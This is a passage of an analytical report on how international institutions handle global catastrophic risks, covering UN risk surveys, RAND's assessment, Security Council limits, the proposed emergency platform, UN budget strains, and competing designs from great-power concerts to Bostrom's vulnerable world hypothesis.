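The sample was also unbalanced. Europe and Northern America have about a seventh of the world's people but supplied 46% of the respondents, while Central and Southern Asia has about a quarter and supplied 7%. People can also be wrong about institutions they seldom deal with. Respondents gave events in space the lowest score, although cooperation on spotting asteroids works well; solar storms may have pulled the score down. They also thought the world was better prepared for geoengineering disasters, which no treaty specifically covers, than for cyberattacks.

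The results were also slow to appear. The think tank IISD dates the report's release to July 2025, more than a year after the survey closed.

### The second edition

Guterres had promised a second edition by December 2026, and it came out on 15 September. According to the United Nations, 1,300 people in 155 countries took part in the survey. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) gives the survey dates as 19 February to 24 April, so this time the results were published less than five months after the survey closed.

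The respondents were much more worried about war. Thirty-six percent expected a large-scale war to affect a significant share of humanity within a year, and 76% expected it within seven years. War rose 16 places in the ranking of how soon each risk might arrive. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* overstates this in its headline, because respondents still rated climate inaction the most important risk overall.

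International institutions were thought to be least prepared for technological threats. According to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026), AI ranked 24th of 28 risks for preparedness, cybersecurity 26th and geoengineering 27th. In the first edition, geoengineering scored about the same as AI.

Biological risks and new pandemics fell further in perceived importance than any other risk in the survey. They ranked in the top ten in several regions in 2024, but in none by 2026. Covid-19 was further in the past by then, but nothing in the survey suggests that pandemics had become less likely, and the Pandemic Agreement was still unfinished. A government that used these rankings to set its budget would cut spending on disease whenever people began to forget the last outbreak.

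The survey is more useful as a guide to politics, because it shows a secretary-general which subjects governments are ready to discuss and which ones someone needs to keep raising. It is a poor substitute for the kind of integrated assessment that Baum and Barrett propose.

### RAND's assessment for the US government

In the United States, by contrast, Congress passed a law in 2022 ordering the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency management agency to assess global catastrophic risks. RAND, a research organisation, did the assessment and published it in October 2024. It covers six threats: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

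The assessment relied on published research and specialists instead of a poll, and considered how likely each catastrophe was, how much harm it could do and how good the evidence was. It concluded that the overall risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade, mainly because of what people do. Volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts are no more likely than they used to be.

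RAND's method is better for judging the size of a danger, although it also relied on judgement where there was little evidence, especially on AI. RAND's subject was narrower, since the UN's 28 risks include debt crises and disinformation, which could weaken a country before a catastrophe. The bigger difference may be that officials had to read RAND's report. The American law also required them to update their plan for catastrophic incidents and test it in an exercise, whereas no government has to act on the UN's report.

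### What policymakers say in private

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and the end of 2020. All of them worked on AI or biotechnology policy, some as officials at the UN, the European Commission, the US Congress and the British government, and others for companies or campaign groups.

Most doubted that existing arrangements would be adequate. In early 2020 a UN health security official said, "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Several expected governments to act only after a disaster, as the United States did on homeland security after 2001.

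Interviewees blamed the way institutions reward people. One international official said that staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization have little reason to look for distant risks because they spend their time on tasks governments assign, on the news and on competing with other agencies for money. Another interviewee compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. Vocabulary is also an obstacle. When a health ministry asks the treasury for money for "preparedness", the treasury will ask what that means and what return it brings, and there is no standard answer. One interviewee avoided the phrase "global catastrophic risk" because it frightened senior leaders.

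Nathan and Hyams conclude that these obstacles are similar across technologies, so it makes sense to treat the governance of catastrophic risk as one problem. This is a reasonable argument for sharing methods and lessons, but a weaker one for creating a new central body, because some interviewees distrusted grand designs. The health security official predicted that turf battles would defeat any "lovely system" somebody invented. Interviewees were more hopeful about small changes, such as new wording in a directive that had steered a significant amount of American money into ethics research.

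Sixteen people cannot represent all policymakers, and the researchers found them by starting with trusted contacts and asking for introductions. The interviews took place before the current generation of AI. Still, the complaint about short-term incentives is consistent with the 2026 survey, in which 86% of respondents thought prevention was underfunded.

### Giving warning

Warnings mostly come from specialist bodies. WHO passes on reports of outbreaks, the International Atomic Energy Agency handles nuclear accidents, and a network of astronomers watches for asteroids. A crisis centre at UN headquarters follows events around the clock, but it relies on reports from others, and no one is required to tell the UN about an AI incident such as the Medicare break-in.

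Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, the secretary-general can bring to the Security Council any matter he thinks may threaten international peace, but he can't make the Council act on it. Guterres invoked the article in December 2023 to call for a ceasefire in Gaza. Two days later the United States vetoed a resolution demanding one.

Hoffman (2024), a scholar of the UN, argues that the world already knows about the dangers but mainly fails to respond quickly and well. This argument fits pandemics and food crises, which experts had repeatedly predicted. It fits AI less well, because the company that built a system may be the only one that knows what has gone wrong.

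### What the Security Council can decide

The Security Council has the strongest legal powers of any international body. It can declare that something threatens the peace, impose sanctions and authorise the use of force, and every UN member must obey its binding decisions. The Charter doesn't define a "threat to the peace", so the Council can apply the term to almost anything. In September 2014 it unanimously declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa such a threat, and urged countries to send help and lift travel bans.

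A UN Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. Any of these five permanent members can therefore block a resolution, but it cannot prevent the Council from discussing a subject, because vetoes do not apply to procedural votes.

| Threat | What happened |
|---|---|
| Terrorism, 2001 | After the September 11 attacks, the Council ordered all states to cut off money to terrorists |
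| Weapons in the hands of non-state actors, 2004 | The Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously |
| Covid-19, 2020 | China and the United States argued over mentioning WHO, and a call for ceasefires took until July |
| Climate change and conflict, 2021 | Russia vetoed a resolution that 12 members supported |
| Nuclear weapons in space, 2024 | Russia vetoed a resolution that 13 members supported |

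The UN Security Council acts most easily against terrorists and smugglers, whom none of its five permanent members wants to protect. It has much more trouble when a permanent member is accused of causing the danger or doesn't want the Council to deal with the subject. This is a serious weakness in managing catastrophic risks, because the five permanent members own about 95% of the world's nuclear warheads, and most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese.

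Even on terrorism, the Security Council now finds it harder to agree. In September 2026 it was due to adopt its first formal statement on the subject in five years, which needed the consent of all 15 members. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that the talks had been tense, partly over the wording on new technology.

When a veto blocks the Security Council, the General Assembly can debate the matter and recommend action, but it can't order anyone to act. Since 2022 it has had to hold a debate after every veto.

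### The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic at the Council

The Security Council first met to discuss AI in 2023. On 23 September 2026, France, which held the presidency that month, invited Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel on AI. Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

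Amodei made the most specific requests. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that he asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify what developers do, and an international system for reporting serious incidents.

The permanent members wanted different things. France called for international rules. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, asked for rigorous testing, stronger defences against misuse, and a way for governments to see what the companies are doing, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, opposed a global regulator and wanted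 governments to build their own expertise and share best practices. Russia argued that each state should set its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

A binding resolution creating an AI regulator would therefore probably face an American veto and perhaps a Russian one. A duty to report serious incidents might have a better chance of passing, because it would not need a regulator, China says it wants cooperation in emergencies, and the United States and China agreed the same week to set up a channel for AI incidents. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons should be easier still to pass, but it would change less, because the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits the weapons.

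Under Russia's position, only governments would take part, so the people who know most about the systems would be absent. The September meeting avoided this problem by inviting the companies to speak, which works for a briefing but would not help much in a sudden emergency.

### The emergency platform

In September 2021, Guterres proposed an "emergency platform" to coordinate the response to any worldwide crisis. It would be a set of arrangements, agreed beforehand, for bringing together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and scientists, rather than a permanent organisation. The UN later said the platform was meant for "complex global shocks", which are sudden events that harm many countries and sectors and exceed any one state's or agency's capacity to respond. The usual examples are the financial crisis of 2008, the Covid-19 pandemic and the rise in food prices after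 Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Hoffman (2024) traces the first three years of the emergency platform proposal in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*. In the 2021 version, the platform would start automatically once a crisis was big enough. A March 2023 policy brief in the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* series instead left the decision to the secretary-general, who would first consult the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council, the countries and regional organisations concerned, and the relevant agencies. The secretary-general would consider how severe the crisis was, how far it reached, how many sectors it involved and whether existing bodies could cope. The brief deliberately set no numerical thresholds.

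Governments then negotiated the text for the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on reforming the UN, and most of their changes made the platform weaker:

- In January 2024 the draft encouraged the secretary-general to write the procedures and convene a platform when a shock occurred.
- In May it called for separate "platforms", each lasting a limited time, so that nobody could mistake them for a new institution.
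- In July it added "national ownership and consent" and a promise not to interfere with the Security Council.
- In August it stated that an armed conflict is not by itself a complex global shock. The secretary-general would now present the procedures for governments to consider, and would "promote" coordination, where earlier he was to coordinate.

World leaders adopted the Pact on 22 September 2024. In Action 54, they asked the secretary-general to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response, "within existing authorities and in consultation with Member States". The request does not mention a platform and gives him no new powers.

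### Why governments objected

Some developing countries insisted that the platform respect their sovereignty, because they did not want a UN official to declare an emergency and then send in outsiders. Hoffman also expected many of them, and China, to argue that the definition favoured rich countries. Under that definition, a shock has to affect a significant share of humanity, and a crisis that large usually affects rich countries too. The poorest countries, about 25 of them, have less than a tenth of the world's people, so a debt crisis that ruined them all might not count.

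Others thought the platform would duplicate the work of existing agencies. Some evidence for this comes from 2014, when the UN created a special mission to coordinate the response to Ebola. Reviewers later criticised the mission for bypassing the UN's normal system for humanitarian emergencies, although the epidemic had already overwhelmed that system when the mission began.

Some of the objections contradict each other. Some critics thought the secretary-general already had the authority to do this, and others thought he would need an amendment to the Charter. Some wanted exact numerical triggers to keep politics out, but the secretary-general thought numbers could mislead. The critics who complained that the platform would bring no extra money had a good point, which Action 54 doesn't address.

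Hoffman supports the platform but accepts that it would deal with the consequences of a crisis and leave its causes alone.

### Do the promised procedures exist?

In the first Global Risk Report, Guterres promised to finish standard operating procedures for complex global shocks by December 2025. The progress log in the United Nations' *Action 54(a)* lists two steps as completed: an internal task team, due by April 2025, and a short paper defining the main terms and mapping existing arrangements, due by June. The next step listed is consultations with governments, planned for the last three months of 2025.

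It lists no operating procedures, finished or in draft, so it offers no public confirmation that Guterres kept his promise. The timetable was tight in any case, since governments that had spent most of 2024 weakening the idea would have had at most three months to comment before the deadline.

In *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026*, Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues (2026) see slow but steady progress on several of the Pact's main goals, while funding and political support for international organisations are falling fast. A formal review of the Pact is due by September 2028.

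### A pandemic and a cyberattack at once

Suppose a new flu virus is spreading in 20 countries when malicious software shuts down container ports and hospital record systems in 30 countries. WHO can declare a pandemic emergency and advise health ministries. No UN agency has a similar role for cyberattacks. Governments have their own technical teams, and since 2024 a UN directory has listed whom they can contact in other countries.

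The two crises soon combine. A vaccine factory has run out of glass vials, and the next shipment is in a port whose computers no longer work. Health officials know which factory matters most but can't influence the order in which ports reopen. The port operators could unload the vials first but don't know which containers hold them. WHO is not responsible for ports, and the software company repairing their computers has never dealt with WHO.

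A platform could put these people in touch. Eight organisations arranging this among themselves would have to connect 28 pairs, whereas a single convener would need only eight contacts. Speed also matters, because cases that double every five days increase eightfold in 15 days.

| Version | Who would start it | What would happen in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 proposal | Nobody, because it starts automatically | It begins once the crisis meets the agreed criteria |
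| 2023 policy brief | The secretary-general, after consultation | It could begin within days, since the crisis scores highly on all four factors |
| August 2024 draft | The secretary-general, under procedures that governments had considered | Governments might argue over whether the cyberattack was part of an armed conflict |
| Action 54 | Nobody has a new power to | The secretary-general can invite people to talk, as he could before |

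If investigators suspected Russia or the United States of the cyberattack, the Security Council would probably be unable to act. In the 2023 design, the suspected country could complain during the consultations but could not stop the platform. This would have been the platform's clearest advantage over the Council.

It would still have no power to make a country share its vaccines or a company hand over its software fix. During Covid-19, governments set up a scheme called COVAX to distribute vaccines fairly, but rich countries still got most of the early doses. Better coordination would have helped only a little, because those governments acted deliberately.

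The secretary-general can also act without an agreed platform, as he did in 2022 when he set up a group on food, energy and finance. But he had weeks to assemble that group, and an attack on ports during a pandemic might leave him only a few days. The 2021 proposal included named contacts in each organisation and regular exercises. The secretary-general could arrange both under Action 54, because neither needs a new legal power. An exercise based on a case like this one would quickly show whether contact details, such as the port operator's phone number, were out of date.

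### Paying for it

The UN is short of cash because some members pay late or not at all. At the end of 2025 they owed about $1.6 billion to its regular budget, a record, and the United States owed most of it. In January 2026 Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse" and said the money could run out by July.

One of the UN's own rules made this worse. Suppose governments approved a budget of $100 but paid only $80, so the UN cut its spending to $75. The rule treated the unspent $25 as savings and credited it against members' next bills, though the UN had only $5 left.

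Guterres began a reform programme called UN80 in March 2025, the year of the UN's 80th anniversary. Under the programme, the UN is looking for savings, reviewing the tasks that governments have given it over the decades, and considering merging agencies. The General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7% less than the year before, and cut thousands of posts.

A team of twelve for global shocks would cost $3 million, or less than a thousandth of the budget, at $250,000 per person including travel and offices. But a department that is losing staff will resent even a dozen new posts elsewhere, and governments that disliked the platform can now say that the UN can't afford it. Existing staff will most likely take on the work alongside their other duties and drop it when they get busy.

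The response would cost far more, and the secretary-general does not control most of that money. Agencies such as the World Food Programme depend on donations, which governments often reserve for a particular country or crisis. If the people running a platform decided that medical supplies were needed more than tents, they could not move money from one to the other without the donors' permission. A reserve fund that could be spent on any large emergency would help more than another coordinator, provided governments paid into it beforehand.

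UN80 could make coordination easier if mergers left fewer agencies. It could also cut the few specialists who understand a rare threat, since an office that plans for something that has never happened looks like an easy place to save money. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide what to keep.

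## Who should coordinate: great powers, clubs, overlapping bodies or one authority?

The next UN secretary-general will be able to invite governments to discuss a catastrophe but not to make them act. Some scholars and officials would instead have coordination led by a few great powers, a club of willing states, many overlapping bodies, or one authority strong enough to overrule governments. Governments have tried the first three, and in 1946 the United States proposed a single authority for nuclear energy.

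### A concert of great powers

The United States, Russia and China control most of the world's nuclear warheads and are home to most of the leading AI companies, so they could carry out much of any agreement they reached without other states. They also have only three bilateral relationships to manage, compared with 18,145 among the 191 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In *A Concert of Powers for a Global Era* (Project Syndicate, 2021), the foreign policy scholars Richard Haass and Charles Kupchan proposed a new group of great powers modeled on the nineteenth-century Concert of Europe. They credit the Concert with keeping the peace for half a century, although no single power dominated and its members had different ideologies.

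Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia formed the Concert of Europe after defeating Napoleon in 1815, and admitted France in 1818. *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (Lascurettes, 2017) identifies four main rules. The great powers gave themselves a special status, promised not to change Europe's borders without consulting each other, agreed to keep meeting, and favoured conservative governments over revolutionary ones. The Concert had no permanent staff. It also had no veto, as *The Concert of Europe* (Müller, 2019) points out, so a power that disagreed could stand aside while the others went ahead.

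The Concert sometimes restrained its own members. Prussia's king had a claim to Neuchâtel, a province that wanted to join Switzerland. France and Britain mediated, and the Swiss got Neuchâtel in return for mostly symbolic concessions.

No two great powers fought each other in Europe for 39 years after 1815. That peace ended in 1854 with the Crimean War, when Britain and France fought Russia over its expansion into Ottoman territory. Müller describes the war as other great powers opposing one that had broken the rules, which is generous given that it killed hundreds of thousands of people. Several more wars followed before another long peace from 1871 to 1914.

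It is hard to say how much of the peace the Concert caused. Governments were exhausted after two decades of fighting and might have avoided another major war without it. Lascurettes replies that there were many serious crises, and that the great powers met more often than ever before to settle them. Historians also disagree about when the Concert ended. Müller thinks it lasted until the eve of the First World War, but anyone who credits it with the peace after 1871 should also count the outbreak of war in 1914 as its failure.

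Smaller countries had little say, though they benefited from the stability, and no European state disappeared between 1815 and 1859. But the great powers ignored the Poles' wish for independence. At the Berlin conference of 1884, they avoided a clash over colonies by sharing them out at the expense of the people who lived there.

The Concert also depended on relations among its members. When revolutions broke out in several countries in 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia wanted to suppress them together, but Britain refused. After 1822 the leading statesmen rarely met in person, although their ambassadors continued to meet.

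The Concert's failure to limit weapons is the most worrying part of its record for anyone who wants a new concert to manage catastrophic risks. Russia suggested limits, but Britain and others resisted, and Müller thinks the arms race contributed considerably to the Concert's collapse.

He would correct these faults by building on the G20, publishing more about its decisions and consulting the countries outside it. The group would prepare agreements for the UN to adopt, and its nuclear-armed members would negotiate limits on all their warheads. This would be fairer than the old Concert, but a group of 20 has 190 relationships between pairs of members to manage, so it would lose much of the advantage of being small. In reply to Haass and Kupchan, an essay from the Council on Foreign Relations called their idea an anachronism that could create more problems than it solved.

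Müller himself doubts that the right leaders exist. In 2019 he thought Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin, Xi Jinping and India's Narendra Modi were very unlikely to found a new concert. He feared that leaders would change their minds only after a disaster as bad as the Napoleonic Wars, the kind of disaster a concert is supposed to prevent. All four men are in power today. Three of them met in Shenzhen in November, but they set up nothing like the Concert's regular conferences.

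### Clubs of willing states

A club needs only its member governments to agree, so it can start quickly. Barrett's work on treaties also suggests that a small group can sustain deeper cooperation than a large one.

In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen, then had to let it go because no law forbade the delivery. The next year George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative. Eleven governments promised to use their existing legal powers to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related equipment. The initiative has no treaty, headquarters or staff, and more than 100 governments have now endorsed it.

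The United States also signed boarding agreements with countries such as Liberia and Panama, which together register about a third of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. If American officers want to search a Liberian ship, Liberia has two hours to object. In 2011 Belize used a similar agreement to give an American destroyer permission to search a ship that officials suspected of carrying missile parts from North Korea to Myanmar. The captain refused to let anybody aboard, but the ship turned back to North Korea.

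Outsiders can't tell how many other shipments the initiative has stopped, because governments keep most operations secret. Bush's officials credited it with the 2003 seizure of centrifuge parts on their way to Libya, but a former State Department official later said that operation was separate. China, India, Indonesia and Pakistan have never joined, and members generally still need permission to stop another country's ship on the high seas. The method also works only for physical cargo, so it can't stop somebody from sending an AI model or a DNA sequence over the internet.

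There is better evidence on the Nuclear Security Summits, because quantities of uranium can be measured. Barack Obama hosted the first in Washington in 2010, with 47 countries taking part, and three more followed by 2016. The leaders issued joint statements, but much of the progress came from individual countries' pledges. Ukraine promised at the first summit to give up its highly enriched uranium and shipped out the last of it in March 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea, where one of Ukraine's research reactors stood.

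According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American think tank, the number of countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material fell from 32 in 2012 to 24 in 2016, but only to 22 by 2023. Some countries might have given up their material anyway, but the slowdown after the nuclear security summits ended in 2016 suggests that the meetings helped. Leaders have a good reason to keep a promise when they are about to face 50 others.

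The Nuclear Security Summits dealt mainly with civilian material, although armed forces hold more than four-fifths of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material. Russia, which has the largest stock, did not attend the 2016 summit.

Supporters of clubs reply that outsiders will join if membership is valuable enough. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would tax all imports from countries outside it. Such a tax could persuade a country that depends on the members' markets to join. It would be less likely to work on the United States or China, which could retaliate. If either country stayed out of a club on AI safety, many of the leading developers could carry on as before.

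### Many overlapping bodies

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, doubted that big problems always need big institutions. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police forces around Indianapolis and found that small departments served residents at least as well as the large city force, though sharing services such as a crime laboratory made sense. She became the best-known advocate of polycentric governance, in which many overlapping bodies make decisions with no single authority above them.

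Ostrom applied the idea to climate change in 2010. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) summarises her argument that people can act at many levels at once, try different policies and copy the ones that work. A city can cut its emissions without waiting for a worldwide treaty. Ostrom acknowledged that some would free ride and that factories might move to places with weaker rules.

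Robert Keohane and David Victor described a similar pattern among international bodies in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). A regime complex is a loosely connected set of regimes that deal with parts of the same problem. The one for climate change includes the UN treaties, the ozone treaty and various agreements among large emitters. Keohane and Victor thought a regime complex could adapt more easily than one comprehensive treaty, because governments can change one part without reopening the rest. They warned that it could become chaotic if its parts worked against each other.

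Overlapping bodies can also back each other up, but only if they do the same job. Suppose four bodies each watch a different threat, and each has an independent 10% chance of failing. The chance that at least one threat goes unwatched is then 34%. If a single body with the same 10% chance of failing watched all four threats, that chance would fall to 10%, but a failure would leave all four unwatched at once. Today's agencies mostly resemble the four separate bodies, since the International Atomic Energy Agency can't take over if the World Health Organization misses an epidemic.

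When several bodies could deal with a subject, governments can choose the one that suits them best, which scholars call forum shopping. Developing countries once wanted a UN trade body to deal with patents and copyright. Richer countries resisted and moved the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization, then to the World Trade Organization (WTO), over the poorer countries' protests. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States has led most successful moves of this kind.

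Campaigners and weaker states can also change forums. After talks in Geneva in the 1990s produced only partial restrictions on landmines, they helped negotiate a complete ban elsewhere. Around 160 countries belong to that treaty today, but China, Russia and the United States, whose armies are among the most powerful, never joined.

Defenders of overlapping bodies expect them to resolve many contradictions by themselves. In trade, the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and many smaller agreements came together under the WTO in 1995. That took almost half a century, which is too long for a technology that changes every few months.

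*UN Specialized Agencies and Governance for Global Risks* points to a simpler cause of contradictions. Health ministers direct the World Health Organization while environment ministers direct the UN's environment programme, and ministries in the same government may hardly talk to each other. The paper proposes large UN reforms, but a prime minister could fix this problem within their own government.

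### When is a central body worth having?

Cihon and colleagues use the history of other treaties to assess, on six criteria, whether one international body should govern AI. A central body tends to have more power and to be cheaper to take part in. It also tends to be slow and brittle, and it has trouble combining strict rules with wide membership. Its effects on forum shopping and coordination depend on how well governments design it.

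Most of these criteria also apply to a body that would cover several threats.

| Criterion | Evidence from other fields | Does it apply across several threats? |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | Negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking WTO rules | Yes, but a powerful body could neglect the threats its leaders care least about |
| Efficiency and participation | Small countries struggle to send people to meetings on hundreds of environmental agreements | Yes, though the body would still need separate experts on each threat |
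| Slowness and brittleness | Nineteen countries took 8 months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947; 125 countries took 91 months in a later round | Yes, and more strongly, because one failure could affect every threat |
| Breadth against depth | Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join | Yes, because a state may accept strict rules on viruses but none on missiles |
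| Forum shopping | Rich countries moved the rules on patents to the WTO | Only where threats overlap, as with a toxin that somebody designs using AI |
| Policy coordination | The ozone treaty encouraged the use of chemicals that warm the planet | Yes, because action against one threat can raise another |

The ozone example is a risk-risk tradeoff. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which leave the ozone layer alone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Its members agreed to phase them down only in 2016, 29 years after they had signed the treaty. Cihon and colleagues blame the lack of a central authority over environmental treaties. Yet the members of the Montreal Protocol solved the problem themselves by amending it, so they needed somebody to press the issue sooner more than they needed a new authority. (The chemicals that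 they banned first were also greenhouse gases, so the treaty still helped the climate.)

Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, because it might achieve little while blocking better efforts. They recommend first watching whether existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate, and fill gaps without outside pressure. When several threats are considered together, it already looks doubtful that these bodies will fill the gaps, since nobody has taken responsibility for solar geoengineering or for planning food supplies after a nuclear war.

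### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international agency control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. If only the agency could lawfully run such plants, any government that built one would clearly be breaking the rules, and inspectors would not have to work out what it intended to do with the plant. The agency would also spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized those on its territory would gain only a short lead over the others.

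Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June. He had added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments ban and destroy the bombs before settling the controls. A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

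Baruch's timetable required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs before anybody could check what the Soviet Union was building. A series of small exchanges might have shared the risk better. Still, Stalin badly wanted a bomb and many American officials did not trust him, so a better timetable might also have failed.

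The proposal came when only one country had the weapon and no company was selling the technology. A single authority over today's threats would face nine nuclear-armed states and many private laboratories. *UN Specialized Agencies and Governance for Global Risks* supports a milder version, in which the UN General Assembly could pass laws binding every country on a limited list of subjects, starting with security and the environment. This would require amending the UN Charter, which any of the Security Council's five permanent members can block.

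### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Future inventions might strengthen the case for one authority. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (useful) or grey (a mixture of good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

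Bostrom's hypothetical example of a black ball is a nuclear bomb that anybody could make from glass, metal and a battery. No government could keep the method secret for long. Almost nobody would want to blow up a city, but among billions of people enough would do it to ruin civilisation.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at controlling them. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He describes four types of vulnerability.

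| Type | What makes the world vulnerable | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Home-made nuclear bombs |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to cause it | Weapons that let whichever side attacks first destroy the other's arsenal |
| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing a little harm | A climate far more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one |
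| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it believing it is safe | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Some hidden dangers are real. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

Bostrom thinks the only general protection against easy mass destruction is policing good enough to stop almost every attempt. Reducing the number of people who want to cause harm would help surprisingly little. Suppose there are 10,000 such people, and the number who would have to act for civilisation to collapse is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000. Halving the group to 5,000 would then cut the risk by only about 7.5%. Bostrom's own estimate of the reduction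 is 5% or 10%.

He describes an extreme system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts an officer when somebody does something suspicious. At $140 per person, covering today's world population would cost about $1.15 trillion a year, or roughly 1% of world output.

Bostrom argues that besides policing, the world would need global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when their security is at stake. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everybody. Governments can also be the danger, as in a surprise nuclear attack. He adds that it may be too late to build the policing or the governance once a technology this dangerous appears, because there might be only hours or days of warning. Even with decades of warning about nuclear war, governments have achieved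 only limited disarmament.

### Tyranny and a single point of failure

A world government with surveillance complete enough to stop any crime could also stop any protest. Dictators have usually had to worry about rebellion at home and rivals abroad, but this government would face neither. Bostrom accepts that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured such a government, political progress might end for good, because nobody could try an alternative and show that it worked better.

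Suppose, using invented numbers, that a world authority would reduce the chance of devastation this century from 10% to 2%, but would have a 0.1% chance each year of falling under a tyranny that nobody could ever remove. Over a century, the risk of tyranny adds up to about 9.5%, so if such a tyranny is as bad as devastation, the authority does slightly more harm than good. If the annual risk is 0.01%, the risk over a century is only about 1%, and the authority looks well worth having. Nobody can estimate the annual risk from experience, since there has never been a world government.

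Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He calls it one reason for stronger policing and global governance, to be weighed against other considerations, and doesn't judge whether they would be desirable overall. He also discusses safeguards, such as a surveillance system that works only when several independent groups give permission. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in certain biology laboratories and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

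*On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rightly objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. But with a powerful enough technology, one group would be enough, and Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

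Bostrom argues persuasively that a world with such a technology would need much stronger control. He says less about whether people could trust those who exercised it. He acknowledges that one superpower imposing its will on everyone else would, in theory, satisfy his argument. The argument is therefore a weak basis for building a world authority now, though a good reason to tighten controls on the technologies most likely to produce a black ball.

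### Comparing the designs

| | Great-power concert | Club of willing states | Overlapping bodies | One strong authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast when the powers agree | Fast to start | Fast in some places, slow overall | Very slow to create, perhaps fast afterwards |
| Inclusion | Low | Limited at first, but others can join | High, though small states can't attend everything | High if all countries have a fair vote |
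| Verification | Great powers may refuse inspectors | Covers members only | Good for chemical weapons, absent for biological ones | Strongest in theory |
| Reach over private actors | Good for companies in the member countries | Companies can move outside the club | Depends on each country's laws | Direct, if governments allow it |
| Handling of tradeoffs | Can bargain across subjects, mostly in the powers' own interest | Weak, because most clubs have one subject | Weak unless the bodies consult each other | Good in theory, but one mistake affects everything |

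The best design depends on the threat. Only the great powers can limit their own arsenals, so a concert of those powers suits that task. Guarding uranium in research reactors suited a club because each country could act separately. Disease monitoring benefits from overlapping bodies, since an extra laboratory may detect what the others missed. If one state could start solar geoengineering alone, a club of opponents would do little unless its members would punish a state that did so.

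### Combining them

Governments already combine a club with a universal rule. Resolution 1540 requires every state to control exports of dangerous materials, and the members of the Proliferation Security Initiative can intercept some of the cargo that gets through. Similarly, the members of Müller's concert would work out compromises, which the UN would turn into law.

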